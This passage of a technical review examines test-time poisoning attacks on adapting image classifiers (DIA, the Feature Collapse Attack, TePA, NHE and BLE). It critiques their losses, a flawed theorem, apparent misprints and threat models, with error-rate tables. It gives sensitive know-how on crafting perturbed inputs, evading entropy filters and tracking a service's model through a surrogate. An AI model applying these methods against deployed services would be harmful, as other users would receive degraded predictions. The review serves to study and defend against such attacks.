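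How much the attack loses also depends on whether the attacker fixes the predicted labels at the start or recomputes them at every step. Suppose the model classifies an image as a dog with a probability of 0.55, the only other candidate is cat, and one step of the attack lowers the dog probability to 0.48. If the label stays "dog", the next step lowers that probability further. If the attacker recomputes the label, it becomes "cat", and the next step pushes the prediction back towards "dog". The prediction would then hover around the boundary for the remaining steps, and its final class would depend partly on luck. Running the attack both ways would show whether this happened.

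Rifat and colleagues also tested TePA, an earlier poisoning attack that, as Su and colleagues describe it, maximises prediction entropy on the attacker's images. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, DIA with predicted labels and TePA gave benign errors within 0.14 points of each other for all five adaptation methods. The two attacks may have been doing nearly the same thing, because DIA with predicted labels pushes predictions away from the current top class, which also makes them less certain. Alternatively, neither attack may have done more harm than any other 8/255 change to 40 images would have. Random noise of the same size would test this, but Rifat and colleagues report no such run.

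They tried *soft labels*, the model's full set of predicted probabilities, and found them about as ineffective as *hard labels*, which name only the most likely class. They give results only for hard labels. The failure of soft labels is weak evidence of noise, because the formula above could also explain it. If the soft labels come from the same pass as the predictions, then $y_c = p_c$ for every class and the gradient is zero. Wu and colleagues' algorithm starts from a perturbation of zero, so an attack with soft labels would have no gradient to follow on its first step. Starting from a small random perturbation, with the labels held fixed, would avoid this.

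Which model supplies the labels could also matter. A diagram in Rifat and colleagues' paper shows the attacker using predictions from the model before the current update. These should be nearly as accurate as the updated model's predictions if the earlier model still recomputes its batch statistics, but they will be much worse if it uses the fixed training statistics. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues measured an error of 43.81 per cent without adaptation and between 16 and 21 per cent with it. Labels from the unadapted model would therefore be wrong more than twice as often, which would make the noise explanation far more plausible. Reporting the accuracy of the predicted labels would be enough to decide this.

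The step settings are less likely to explain the gap. With steps of 2/255, a pixel can cross its permitted range in eight steps, and the attacker has 100. If both kinds of label used the same settings, those settings could cause a gap only by weakening one attack more than the other, for instance because a loss with a weak initial gradient depends more on where the attack starts. Running the attack with several random starts, with more steps, and without the perturbation limit would show whether it had merely got stuck when using predicted labels.

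Whatever the cause, the attacker had enough information to do harm without true labels. One component of the Feature Collapse Attack, Rifat and colleagues' own label-free method, pushes the internal features of benign samples away from their pre-update values. Used alone under the same limits, it raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C to 34.33 per cent, about the same as DIA with true labels. The label gap therefore measures how badly DIA's cross-entropy loss works with substitute labels, not how much safer a service is when the attacker has no labels.

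### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No other group appears to have published a replication. Rifat and colleagues do not specify when the labels are computed or where the DIA runs start, but they link to a public code repository that should show both.

Su and colleagues tested a modified version of DIA in which the attacker can't see other users' images. The attack alters half of the attacker's own images to raise the cross-entropy on the other half, whose true labels the attacker can supply. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, this raised TENT's error from 19.72 to 26.04 per cent, but EATA's only from 18.03 to 18.94. DIA can therefore become weak even when the labels are correct. Nguyen and Nguyen cite both DIA and the Feature Collapse Attack, but their own attack doesn't need true labels because it is targeted.

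The closest related experiment, by largely the same authors, concerns radio signals. In *ADA*, Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues attacked models that identify which of 24 modulation schemes a signal uses. They argue that true labels are even less realistic in this setting, because a person can't readily label a radio signal by inspecting it, as they could a photograph. Their label-free attack outperformed DIA by up to 20.3 per cent, though by only 3.12 per cent when the victim used EATA. They ran DIA "under identical conditions" but do not specify whether it received true or predicted labels. Part of that advantage may therefore be another instance of the label gap, unless DIA had true labels, in which case the label-free attack did better with less information.

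## How does the Feature Collapse Attack work without labels?

The Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) replaces DIA's cross-entropy loss with distances between *features*, the numbers that a network's last hidden layer computes for an image, which the final layer turns into class scores. An attacker who has the model and the images can compute features without labels, but still needs to see the benign samples. Rifat and colleagues designed FCA for the indiscriminate goal.

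### Neural collapse

The losses take their inspiration from a regularity in how classifiers train. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this last phase the features settled into a simple geometric pattern, which they named *neural collapse*. FCA draws on three of its properties:

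- *Variability collapse*: the features of all training images in class $c$ converge to one point, the class mean $\mu_c$.
- *Equinorm*: the class means come to lie at equal distances from the global mean $\mu_G$, the average over all classes.
- *Nearest class centre*: the network's predictions come to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class whose mean lies nearest to the image's features.

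With three classes, the features end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle with the global mean at its centre. The model then misclassifies an image only if the image's features move closer to another corner. Papyan and colleagues also found that the final layer's weights for each class come to point in the direction from the global mean to that class's mean. FCA does not use this property, though it could.

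All of this describes labelled training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 showed variability collapse on the training set but not on the test set, which contains new images from the same source.

Corrupting an image moves its features further from the pattern. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how far the features of ImageNet-C images lay from the final layer's weights for each class. When the model misclassified an image, its features lay much closer to the weights of the predicted class than to those of the correct class, and the difference grew as corruptions such as noise or snow became more severe. They also note that class means can't be computed during adaptation, because sorting images by class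 requires labels.

FCA targets batches of corrupted, unlabelled images, so it cannot rely on true collapse. It needs only the weaker condition that an image is more likely to get a wrong prediction when its features move far from their usual place.

### The risk formula

Rifat and colleagues derive their losses from the *robust risk*, the chance that a model errs on an image that somebody may alter within the perturbation limit. This risk has two parts. The *natural risk* is the chance that the model errs on the unaltered image. The *boundary risk* is the chance that the model gets the unaltered image right but some permitted alteration would change the prediction.

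Both parts depend on the true label $y$. To find something an attacker can estimate, Rifat and colleagues rewrite the boundary risk as a product. With $F(x)$ for the predicted class and "flip" for the event that a permitted alteration would change the prediction, their Theorem 1 states

$$R = \Pr\big(F(x) \neq y\big) + \Pr(\text{flip}) \cdot \Pr\big(F(x) = y\big)$$

An attacker can check whether a prediction has flipped without labels, and can use the model's confidence to estimate roughly how likely a prediction is to be right. The formula therefore suggests that the attacker should make errors more likely in general and try to change predictions, especially those that are probably right.

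The theorem is false as a general statement. Its proof starts correctly, from the average over all images of a product of two indicators, one for "flip" and one for "right". It then conditions on the image, which turns the indicator for "right" into a probability:

$$R_{bdy} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{flip}\} \cdot \Pr(y = F(x) \mid x)\big]$$

In the last step, Rifat and colleagues replace this average of a product with the product of two averages. That is valid only if the two factors are uncorrelated, which the theorem does not require.

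Two equally likely images are enough for a counterexample to the theorem. The model misclassifies the first, and a small alteration would change its prediction. It classifies the second correctly, and no permitted alteration changes that prediction. The natural risk is 0.5. The boundary risk is zero, because no correctly classified image can have its prediction changed, so the true robust risk is 0.5. The theorem's formula gives 0.75, because it multiplies the 0.5 chance that a prediction can be changed by the 0.5 chance that it is correct, then adds the product, 0.25, to the natural risk.

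The formula can also understate the risk. If only the correctly classified image could be flipped, the true risk would be 1 and the formula would again give 0.75. The error equals the covariance of the two factors, which can't exceed 0.25 in magnitude, so both examples show the largest possible error. In practice the formula probably overstates the risk, because wrong predictions tend to be less confident and so easier to flip.

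The mistake matters little for the attack itself. FCA's loss multiplies each image's confidence by that same image's change, so it follows the valid line of the proof and not the faulty last step. Rifat and colleagues also judge the attack by counting the errors it causes, which the wrong theorem does not affect. But Theorem 1 cannot support their claim that the losses give high-quality estimates of the risk. The losses add up distances between vectors, and their value is neither a probability nor a bound on one.

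A second, more basic mismatch between theory and attack is that boundary risk concerns alterations to the image whose prediction changes, while FCA changes the model and leaves the benign images alone. The experiments measure benign error, which is the natural risk of the adapted model and doesn't include boundary risk. The increase in benign error depends on how many correct predictions the attack turns wrong, minus how many wrong ones it turns correct. An attacker without labels can change more predictions and concentrate on those that are probably correct, as FCA's most effective loss does.

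### Three losses

Write $h_i$ for the features of benign image $i$ before the update, $h'_i$ for its features afterwards, and $d$ for a distance between two vectors. The losses are

$$L_{ncc} = \sum_i d\big(h_i, \mu_{\hat{c}_i}\big), \qquad L_{col} = \sum_i d\big(h_i, \mu_G\big), \qquad L_{sc} = \sum_i d\big(h_i, h'_i\big)$$

The *nearest centroid loss* $L_{ncc}$ measures how far an image lies from the centroid of its predicted class $\hat{c}_i$. The attacker computes this centroid by averaging the features of all images in the batch that the model assigns to that class. Raising the loss pushes images out of their own clusters. This follows the nearest-class-centre property, since an image far from its own centroid is more likely to be closer to another class's centroid.

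Rifat and colleagues expected these centroids to be unreliable because they are based on few images and on predicted labels. So they added the *feature collapse loss* $L_{col}$, which measures the images' distance from the batch's global mean and needs no classes. The attack lowers this loss, which moves all the images towards the same point and makes them harder to tell apart.

The *feature scattering loss* $L_{sc}$ compares an image's features before and after the update. It contains no classes or centroids. Rifat and colleagues motivate it by variability collapse: tight clusters leave little room for overlap, so scattering the features makes overlap more likely. They weight each image's term by the model's confidence in its prediction, $p_i$, and combine the three losses as

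$$L = L_{ncc} - L_{col} + p \cdot L_{sc}$$

where the weighting by $p$ applies image by image.

The printed formulas for $L_{ncc}$ and $L_{col}$ use features from the model before the update. With stored normalisation statistics, a benign image's features under the old model do not depend on the malicious images, so the attacker could not use either loss to decide how to change a pixel. Yet the collapse loss alone raised the benign error by more than three points on CIFAR-10-C, so the implementation presumably computes these losses on the updated model, or recomputes the batch statistics with the malicious images included.

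### Distance or similarity?

Rifat and colleagues call $d$ a distance and give cosine distance as an example, but later write that they use cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it is 0 for those vectors. Because the algorithm raises $L$ at every step, swapping the two would reverse the attack.

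Suppose that class A images have features near (3, 1), class B images have features near (1, 3), and the global mean is (2, 2). The attack moves one class A image from (3, 1) to (2, 2.2), just across the boundary into class B. In this example, the confidence is 0.9 and the class A centroid stays fixed at (3, 1).

| Quantity | Cosine distance, unmoved | Cosine distance, moved | Cosine similarity, unmoved | Cosine similarity, moved |
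|---|---|---|---|---|
| To class A centroid | 0 | 0.128 | 1 | 0.872 |
| To global mean | 0.106 | 0.001 | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| To features before the update | 0 | 0.128 | 1 | 0.872 |
| Total loss $L$ | −0.106 | 0.242 | 1.006 | 0.658 |

If the loss uses distances, it is higher for the moved image, so raising $L$ favors changes like this one. Similarities make the loss higher for the unmoved image, in which case raising $L$ would protect the victim's prediction. Since error rates rose sharply in the experiments, the code must either use distances or lower a loss built from similarities. The published code should show which, and this is the first thing to check when implementing FCA from the formulas alone.

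The sign of the collapse term needs a separate check, because pushing features away from the global mean might also do harm. The loss's name and minus sign both imply that it pulls features towards the mean. Rifat and colleagues describe ADA, the earlier attack on radio classifiers, as similarly pulling features towards the centre of the batch. But ADA's printed algorithm moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, which pushes features away from the centre.

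### The algorithm

FCA uses projected gradient descent with the sign reversed, because the attacker wants to raise the loss:

1. Set the perturbation of every malicious pixel to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and keep a copy of the current model.
2. Add the perturbation to the malicious images and combine them with the benign samples.
3. Run the service's adaptation method on the batch to obtain the updated model.
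4. Compute the features of the benign samples under the old and the updated model.
5. Compute $L$ and its gradient with respect to the perturbation.
6. Move every malicious pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises $L$, then cut the perturbation back to at most 8/255 and the pixel to its valid range.
7. Return to step 2 until 100 rounds are complete.

Step 3 imitates the service's full update, which DIA's single-level shortcut avoids. The white-box attacker must therefore know which adaptation method the service runs.

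The starting value of 0.5 is odd because it is about 16 times the permitted maximum. Clipping in the first round therefore sets the perturbation to +8/255 whatever the gradient was, except where a pixel reaches white first. ADA, by contrast, starts from zero. If the printed value is right, a loss that gave the attacker no useful gradient would still make the malicious images slightly brighter. Uniformly brightened images would therefore be a good baseline for judging the weaker losses, but Rifat and colleagues do not report one.

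### Which loss does the work?

Rifat and colleagues tested every combination of the three losses on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the results for TeBN. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

| Losses used | Benign error (%) | Added error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 19.98 | – |
| Nearest centroid | 21.21 | 1.23 |
| Feature collapse | 23.22 | 3.24 |
| Feature scattering | 34.33 | 14.35 |
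| Collapse and centroid | 23.24 | 3.26 |
| Scattering and collapse | 35.91 | 15.93 |
| Scattering and centroid | 37.91 | 17.93 |
| All three | 38.87 | 18.89 |

Scattering alone accounts for 76 per cent of the full attack's effect on TeBN and 73 to 88 per cent on the other four methods. It is also the loss that depends least on neural collapse, so FCA's success is poor evidence that corrupted test images follow the collapse pattern.

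The nearest centroid loss has almost no effect on its own, and on EATA it even lowered the benign error from 23.05 to 22.01 per cent. Like DIA with predicted labels, it pushes each image away from the class the model already assigns to it, which adds no error when that class is wrong. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that misclassified images lie close to the wrong class. Combined with scattering, however, the centroid loss adds 3.58 points. Scattering rewards movement in any direction, and the centroid loss may help by favouring directions that lead out of the predicted class.

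### How many images make a centroid?

The centroids should work best on CIFAR-10-C. A batch of 200 holds about 20 images per class, so each image contributes only about a twentieth of the centroid that the loss compares it with. On CIFAR-100-C, the same batch size gives two images per class on average, so each centroid is roughly the midpoint between two images.

On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, a random batch of 200 images contains about 181 different classes, and about 82 per cent of the images are the only one from their class. The model groups images by its predictions, not their true classes, so the real numbers will differ somewhat, but most centroids must still consist of a single image. If the attacker computes such an image's features and its centroid in the same pass, the distance between them is always zero and the loss has no gradient. If the centroid comes from the old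 model and the features from the updated one, the loss measures how far the image has moved from its own earlier position, which is the same as feature scattering.

This could explain why FCA has an advantage on CIFAR-10-C but not on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, scattering alone does about as much damage to TeBN as DIA with true labels, and the other two losses account for nearly all of FCA's lead. On ImageNet-C, the centroid loss has little to act on, and FCA has no lead. Rifat and colleagues instead suggest that neural collapse holds less well when there are more classes. Testing the same combinations of losses on ImageNet-C would help distinguish the two explanations. If the centroids are the problem, removing the centroid loss there should make no difference.

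The final layer's weights may provide better centroids. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses them in place of class means in its adaptation method, since the two point the same way in a collapsed network. An attacker with the model already has these weights. They exist for every class, even those missing from the batch, so an image that is the only one assigned to its class would no longer serve as its own centroid. The attacker would still have to choose each image's class by prediction, and Lin and colleagues warn that points fixed during training may not suit shifted data. Rifat and colleagues do not test this variant.

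### Results against DIA with true labels

The main comparison uses the same white-box settings as the predicted-label runs. Each cell gives two benign error percentages, first under FCA and then under DIA with true labels.

| Benchmark | TeBN | TENT | EATA | SAR | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 38.87 / 34.11 | 37.95 / 33.62 | 40.15 / 36.80 | 37.33 / 33.50 | 38.37 / 34.39 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 64.03 / 64.21 | 62.21 / 62.64 | 63.97 / 63.76 | 62.12 / 62.57 | 63.23 / 63.45 |
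| ImageNet-C | 51.06 / 51.54 | 50.63 / 50.65 | 49.06 / 49.54 | 50.22 / 52.06 | 50.33 / 51.23 |

On CIFAR-10-C, FCA does more damage than DIA against all five methods, by 3.35 to 4.76 points. For TeBN, this means about 30 additional errors among 160 benign samples, compared with about 23 under DIA. On CIFAR-100-C, the two attacks are within half a point of each other, and Rifat and colleagues report no error ranges, so the results are too close to rank. On ImageNet-C, FCA is slightly weaker than DIA against every method, and the largest gap is 1.84 points, against SAR.

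The pattern was the same with MobileNet-v2. FCA raised TeBN's error to 39.33 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 35.54 per cent for DIA. On ImageNet-C, the two attacks were almost equal, at 71.44 per cent for FCA and 71.56 per cent for DIA.

### Less knowledge, smaller batches, fewer malicious images

Rifat and colleagues also ran FCA in the grey-box setting and report that it loses only about 2 per cent of its effectiveness. That figure is in percentage points of error. On ImageNet-C, where FCA adds only about seven points of error, TeBN's error under the attack fell from 51.06 to 49.03 per cent, so the attack lost more than a quarter of its effect. On CIFAR-10-C, the error fell from 38.87 to 36.03 per cent, a loss of 15 per cent of the effect. FCA still did more damage on CIFAR-10-C than grey-box DIA with true labels, which raised the error to 33.22 per cent.

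For TeBN, these drops may partly reflect the same unexplained difference between the two sets of runs that affected DIA. FCA might also compute the "before" features using statistics left over from the previous batch, and a grey-box attacker would not have those statistics.

One grey-box figure is almost certainly a misprint. For SAR on CIFAR-100-C, the table lists an error of 69.91 per cent under FCA, nearly eight points above the white-box error of 62.12. For the other four methods, the grey-box error is one to four points below the white-box error. A value of 59.91 would fit this pattern, but the figure is not reliable enough to use in comparisons until someone checks it.

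Smaller batches make the centroids worse, so Rifat and colleagues varied the batch size on CIFAR-100-C. With 64 images per batch, more than half the images should be the only one from their class. Against TeBN, FCA was 1.95 points behind DIA at that size, 0.69 points behind with 128 images, and 0.18 points behind with 200. Against all five methods, FCA did worse relative to DIA with 64 images than with 200. Rifat and colleagues conclude that FCA does not weaken significantly in small batches. This fairly describes the size of the effect, but the effect is in the direction that poor centroids would produce.

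Error rates under attack were higher in smaller batches. For TeBN, the rate was 68.98 per cent with 64 images and 64.03 per cent with 200. Statistics from fewer images are noisier even without an attacker, and Rifat and colleagues do not give the error without an attack at each batch size, so these results do not establish that the attack is stronger in small batches.

The number of malicious images matters much more. The table shows TeBN's benign error on CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200. The last column gives an estimate of how many additional errors each malicious image causes under FCA, taking 19.98 per cent as the error without an attack.

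| Malicious samples | FCA (%) | DIA with true labels (%) | Added errors per malicious image, FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 25.11 | 23.33 | 1.0 |
| 20 (10%) | 31.22 | 26.33 | 1.0 |
| 40 (20%) | 38.77 | 34.11 | 0.8 |
| 80 (40%) | 49.81 | 45.33 | 0.4 |

An attacker with ten images causes about ten additional errors among the 190 benign samples. More malicious images cause more errors in total, but each image adds fewer, partly because fewer benign samples are still classified correctly.

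The same experiment contains another probable misprint. DIA's error against SoTTA is given as 36.75 per cent with 20 malicious samples, higher than the 34.39 per cent with 40. The correct figure is probably 26.75, since the other four methods range from 25.44 to 27.64 per cent with 20 malicious samples. If 36.75 were correct, it would be the only case in this experiment where DIA beats FCA, but Rifat and colleagues write that FCA has the higher error throughout. Two other inconsistencies are harmless. FCA's result for TeBN is 38.77 per cent here and 38.87 elsewhere, and its result for SAR on CIFAR-100-C is 62.21 in one table and 62.12 in another.

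### How can an attack without labels beat one with them?

An attacker who has the true labels can ignore them and run FCA, so the strongest attack with labels is at least as harmful as FCA. On CIFAR-10-C, FCA brought TeBN's error to 38.87 per cent, so the worst-case error is at least that high. DIA with true labels reached 34.11 per cent, at least 4.76 points below the worst case.

On the other two benchmarks, FCA mostly did slightly less damage than DIA. This leaves the question open, because two attacks that reach similar error rates may both be far below the maximum.

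DIA is probably weak on CIFAR-10-C because it uses cross-entropy, whose gradients are largest for images the model already gets wrong. FCA instead gives more weight to confident predictions, which are the most likely to be right and so can still be made wrong. Cosine distance also cannot exceed 2, so no single image can dominate the total, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. FCA also imitates the full update and starts from a different point, which may contribute too. Rifat and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time.

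The two attacks differ in so many ways that the difference between their error rates does not measure how much labels help an attacker. Comparing ordinary FCA with a version that uses true labels would show how much labels help FCA. That version is easy to construct, since the experimenter would only need to compute the centroids from the true classes and replace each confidence weight with 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong. Rifat and colleagues do not report this comparison.

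## What else must the attacker know besides labels?

An attacker who runs FCA needs no labels but has to read all the other images in the batch before the service processes them. On an ordinary service, only an insider could do that. A customer sees only their own images and, at best, has a copy of the model from before adaptation began.

Nguyen and Nguyen's table of threat models lists FCA as having no access to other users' data, but FCA computes its loss on the features of the benign samples. The table also lists FCA as targeted, although FCA's goal is indiscriminate. Both entries fit not the original attack but the modified version that Nguyen and Nguyen ran as a baseline, in which the attacker uses their own images in place of other users' images.

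### Attacking through a separately trained model

An earlier attack, TePA, requires the attacker to know what kind of data the developers trained on, but not to have other users' images or the service's model. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can only submit images and cannot see the model's parameters, gradients, probabilities or even predicted labels. The attacker trains a separate model, a *surrogate*, on similar data, optimises images to disturb it, and sends them to the service. Images crafted to disturb one model often disturb another. The surrogate can have a different architecture from the service's model. According to Su and colleagues, the published code uses an 11-layer VGG network as the surrogate for an 18-layer residual network, with both trained on the clean CIFAR-10 training set.

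TePA maximises the entropy of the surrogate's predictions, which can be computed without labels. But the attacker must first train the surrogate, and training a classifier ordinarily takes labelled images. TePA therefore still depends on labelled source data, which an attacker can download if the developers used a public dataset but may never obtain if they used private records.

Cong and colleagues reduced one adapted model's accuracy from 76.20 to 41.83 per cent with ten malicious images. The model used test-time training, the older method that learns from a rotation task. This method adapts to one image at a time, so different users' images never share a batch. But the version they tested keeps its updates, so the malicious images harm all later users. Adapting to single images keeps users' predictions independent only if the service restores the original model after each image.

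Su and colleagues object that TePA's attacker submits all the malicious images before any other user's image arrives, which a customer could hardly arrange on a running service. The objection may not apply to every experiment, because in the TePA paper Cong and colleagues describe malicious and benign samples as sharing one stream. They report a drop of 6.13 points when malicious samples made up a tenth of the data.

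### An attacker with only a customer's view

Su and colleagues propose stricter conditions. Their grey-box attacker knows only the initial model and cannot see other users' images. The attacker submits images while others are using the service, and can send only a limited share of the traffic. Every query counts towards that share, including harmless ones sent to gather information.

To follow the model as it changes, the attacker keeps a surrogate that starts as a copy of the initial model. Whenever the service returns its predictions for the attacker's images, the attacker trains the surrogate to reproduce them, by minimising

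$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\big]$$

averaged over those images. Here $h$ stands for the predicted probabilities, $\theta_t$ for the service's current parameters and $\hat\theta_t$ for the surrogate's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, taken in both directions so that neither model's confident predictions dominate. This requires a service that returns a probability for every class. Su and colleagues do not test a service that returns only the most likely class, which would tell the attacker much less.

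The attacker also needs a substitute for the images they cannot see. The modified DIA described earlier uses some of the attacker's own images as stand-ins, but Su and colleagues found this inefficient. The malicious images mostly disturb the normalisation of the stand-ins beside them, an effect that ends with the batch, and the stand-ins use up half the attacker's queries. They instead compute the attack loss on the malicious images themselves and add a *feature-consistency* term, which keeps each malicious image similar to its clean original inside the network:

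$$L_{reg} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l, \Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu^l, \tilde\Sigma^l)\big)$$

For each of $L$ layers, $\mu^l$ and $\Sigma^l$ are the mean and covariance of the clean image's features just before normalisation, and a tilde marks the same quantities for the malicious image. Each layer's term has its own weight, which starts at zero and grows slowly while the two sets of features differ. If a layer added 1 to the penalty's gradient at each of the 40 steps, its weight would end at 0.04, so the term discourages differences without forbidding them.

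The term acts on intermediate layers and leaves the final output free. Su and colleagues explain in their appendix that the malicious images look ordinary in the early layers but lead to wrong predictions. When the model adapts to them, it strengthens the link between ordinary early features and wrong answers, so it does worse on later users' images. This explanation fits the term better than their justification from learning theory, which is that a loss has about the same average on two sets of images from the same distribution. Taken literally, that principle would rule the attack out, because the model would treat malicious images the same as clean ones if their distributions were identical.

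The attack therefore does its harm through the parameters that the gradient step changes. The main text describes one batch containing both malicious and benign images, but the appendix places malicious batches between benign ones, and the final formula normalises the malicious images by their own statistics. If malicious and benign images never share a batch, TeBN should be immune, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. But Su and colleagues did not test it. DIA, by contrast, works almost entirely through the batch statistics.

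### Two losses that use the attacker's own labels

Su and colleagues pair the feature-consistency term with either of two attack losses. Notch High Entropy (NHE) makes the model undecided among all the wrong classes. For an image with true label $y$ and $K$ possible classes, it minimises

$$-\sum_k Q_k \log h_k(\tilde x), \qquad Q_k = \begin{cases} 0 & k = y \\ \frac{1}{K-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

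With ten classes, the target is a probability of 1/9 for each wrong class and zero for the correct one, whereas TePA's loss would push every class towards 1/10. When TENT then sharpens the prediction, it may favour the correct class, but setting that class's target to zero makes this unlikely.

Su and colleagues also argue that high-entropy images cause large parameter updates. This cannot be true at the attack's exact target, where nine classes share the probability equally and the tenth has none. The gradient of the entropy $H$ with respect to the score of class $k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$, which is zero there for every class. The damage presumably comes from images that fall a little short of the target, because TENT amplifies any slight preference the model still has for a wrong class.

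Methods such as EATA skip high-entropy images, so Su and colleagues designed Balanced Low Entropy (BLE) to get past such filters by aiming for confident wrong predictions. BLE pairs every class with one wrong class and uses each wrong class only once, favouring pairs that the model already confuses. For example, it might push cats to be classified as dogs, and dogs as horses. The attack then minimises the cross-entropy towards the assigned class. Without the one-to-one rule, the malicious images would tend to end up in a single class, and EATA and similar methods would give them less weight.

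Both losses use the true labels of the attacker's own images. The attacker can easily get these labels by taking images from a labelled collection or photographing a known object.

Suitable images may be harder to find than their labels. Su and colleagues write that the attacker can start from any public images, but in their experiments the attacker's images come from the same corrupted test sets as the benign ones, so they have the same kind and strength of corruption. To match this on a real service, the attacker would need to know how other users' cameras degrade their images.

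### How much damage does this attacker do?

Su and colleagues used the highest corruption severity and kept the model's updates from one corruption to the next. Half of all submitted images were malicious. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 76/255, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. They adapted the older attacks to the same conditions by running them on the original checkpoint without the feature-consistency term. The table gives benign error on CIFAR-10-C.

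| Method | No attack (%) | Adapted DIA (%) | Adapted TePA (%) | BLE (%) | NHE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 26.04 | 33.78 | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| RPL | 21.00 | 21.87 | 22.36 | 51.99 | 72.40 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 18.94 | 23.37 | 45.20 | 29.73 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 18.56 | 17.75 | 34.00 | 18.67 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 19.46 | 19.53 | 26.80 | 24.56 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.72 | 16.57 | 18.12 | 17.54 |
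| ROID | 16.37 | 17.77 | 18.76 | 19.06 | 17.00 |
| Average | 18.28 | 20.05 | 21.73 | 35.61 | 36.25 |

RPL resembles TENT but trains on the model's predicted labels, with a loss that tolerates some errors in those labels. TTAC matches the features of incoming images to those of the training data. ROID weights samples by certainty and diversity, and it keeps blending the original parameters back into the model.

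NHE raises the average error across the seven methods more than BLE does only because two of them, TENT and RPL, have no filter against uncertain images. These two account for 84 per cent of the total error NHE adds. Averaged over the other five, error is 17.44 per cent without an attack, 21.50 under NHE and 28.64 under BLE. NHE raises CoTTA's error by only about one point.

The attacks' effect also depends on the share of images the attacker controls. Su and colleagues repeated the attacks on TENT, EATA and SAR with smaller shares. With 10 per cent of the images, NHE still raised TENT's error from 20.72 to 39.20 per cent, but no other combination of attack and method added more than 4.3 percentage points. At that share, only NHE against TENT can fairly be called effective, although Su and colleagues describe both attacks as effective at every share they tried.

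On CIFAR-100-C, average error over the same seven methods rose from 37.77 per cent to 48.69 under BLE and 53.65 under NHE. TENT is a poor measure of an attack's strength there because its error without an attack was already 60.25 per cent, worse than the 46.23 per cent of a model that never adapts. It had probably begun to collapse on its own. One of the older poisoning attacks in the comparison, which pushes each image towards the next class in the list, reduced TENT's error to 33.87 per cent.

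Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for an attacker who uses the older attacks and sees only what a customer sees. It does not hold for TENT or RPL under NHE, where an attacker with half the traffic and a generous perturbation limit causes far more errors than adaptation had prevented.

### Does this attacker need the labels at all?

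Su and colleagues did not run NHE or BLE with predicted labels, so neither attack has a measured performance gap between true and predicted labels. Their ablation allows a rough comparison with TePA, whose loss uses no labels. When the attacker computes the attacks being compared on the original checkpoint and leaves out the feature-consistency term, they differ only in their loss.

| Benchmark | Method | TePA, no labels (%) | NHE, attacker's own labels (%) |
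|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 33.78 | 63.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 23.37 | 23.76 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SAR | 19.53 | 19.52 |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 75.79 | 85.48 |
| CIFAR-100-C | EATA | 36.74 | 39.37 |
| CIFAR-100-C | SAR | 35.79 | 38.76 |

NHE has a large advantage against TENT on CIFAR-10-C and a modest one or none elsewhere. On ImageNet-C, Su and colleagues compared full attacks on four methods. NHE reached an average error of 68.04 per cent, and TePA's 65.72 per cent exceeded BLE's 63.96. It makes sense that the notch matters less when there are many classes, because a uniform prediction over 1,000 classes already gives the correct class almost no probability.

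Even the closest of these comparisons does not measure the value of labels exactly, because maximising entropy and minimising the cross-entropy to a fixed target are different calculations and can produce different images even without a notch. An experimenter could measure that value by also running NHE with a uniform target that includes the correct class.

Using predicted labels would probably weaken NHE less than DIA. When a predicted label is wrong, NHE's notch falls on a wrong class, and the target gives the correct class a probability of 1/9. The image is still highly ambiguous, so it should have roughly the same effect as a TePA image. In DIA, a wrong label makes the attack push the model away from an error.

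BLE is more exposed. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, and BLE has paired "cat" with "dog", the attack will train the model towards the right answer. BLE favours pairs that the model confuses, so this may happen fairly often. Nobody has tested either prediction.

### What is access to the model worth?

The same ablation shows how much the attacker gains from following the adapted model. The table reports the benign error on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR, with the feature-consistency term included. Without an attack, this average is 18.90 per cent.

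| Model the attacker computes on | BLE (%) | NHE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 27.74 | 26.38 |
| Surrogate trained on returned probabilities | 42.02 | 42.72 |
| The service's current model | 45.48 | 42.46 |

The surrogate recovers about 80 per cent of the difference between the checkpoint and the current model for BLE, and all of it for NHE. Hiding the adapted parameters therefore gives very little protection to a service that returns full probabilities.

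BLE depends on the feature-consistency term. With the surrogate but without the term, BLE's average error is 20.03 per cent, barely above the error without an attack. For NHE, the term adds less than five points with the surrogate and weakens the attack with the original checkpoint, where leaving it out raises the average error from 26.38 to 35.43 per cent. An attacker who receives no probabilities from the service can still raise TENT's error to 63 per cent, using a public checkpoint and images whose labels they know.

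### A trigger in the victim's image
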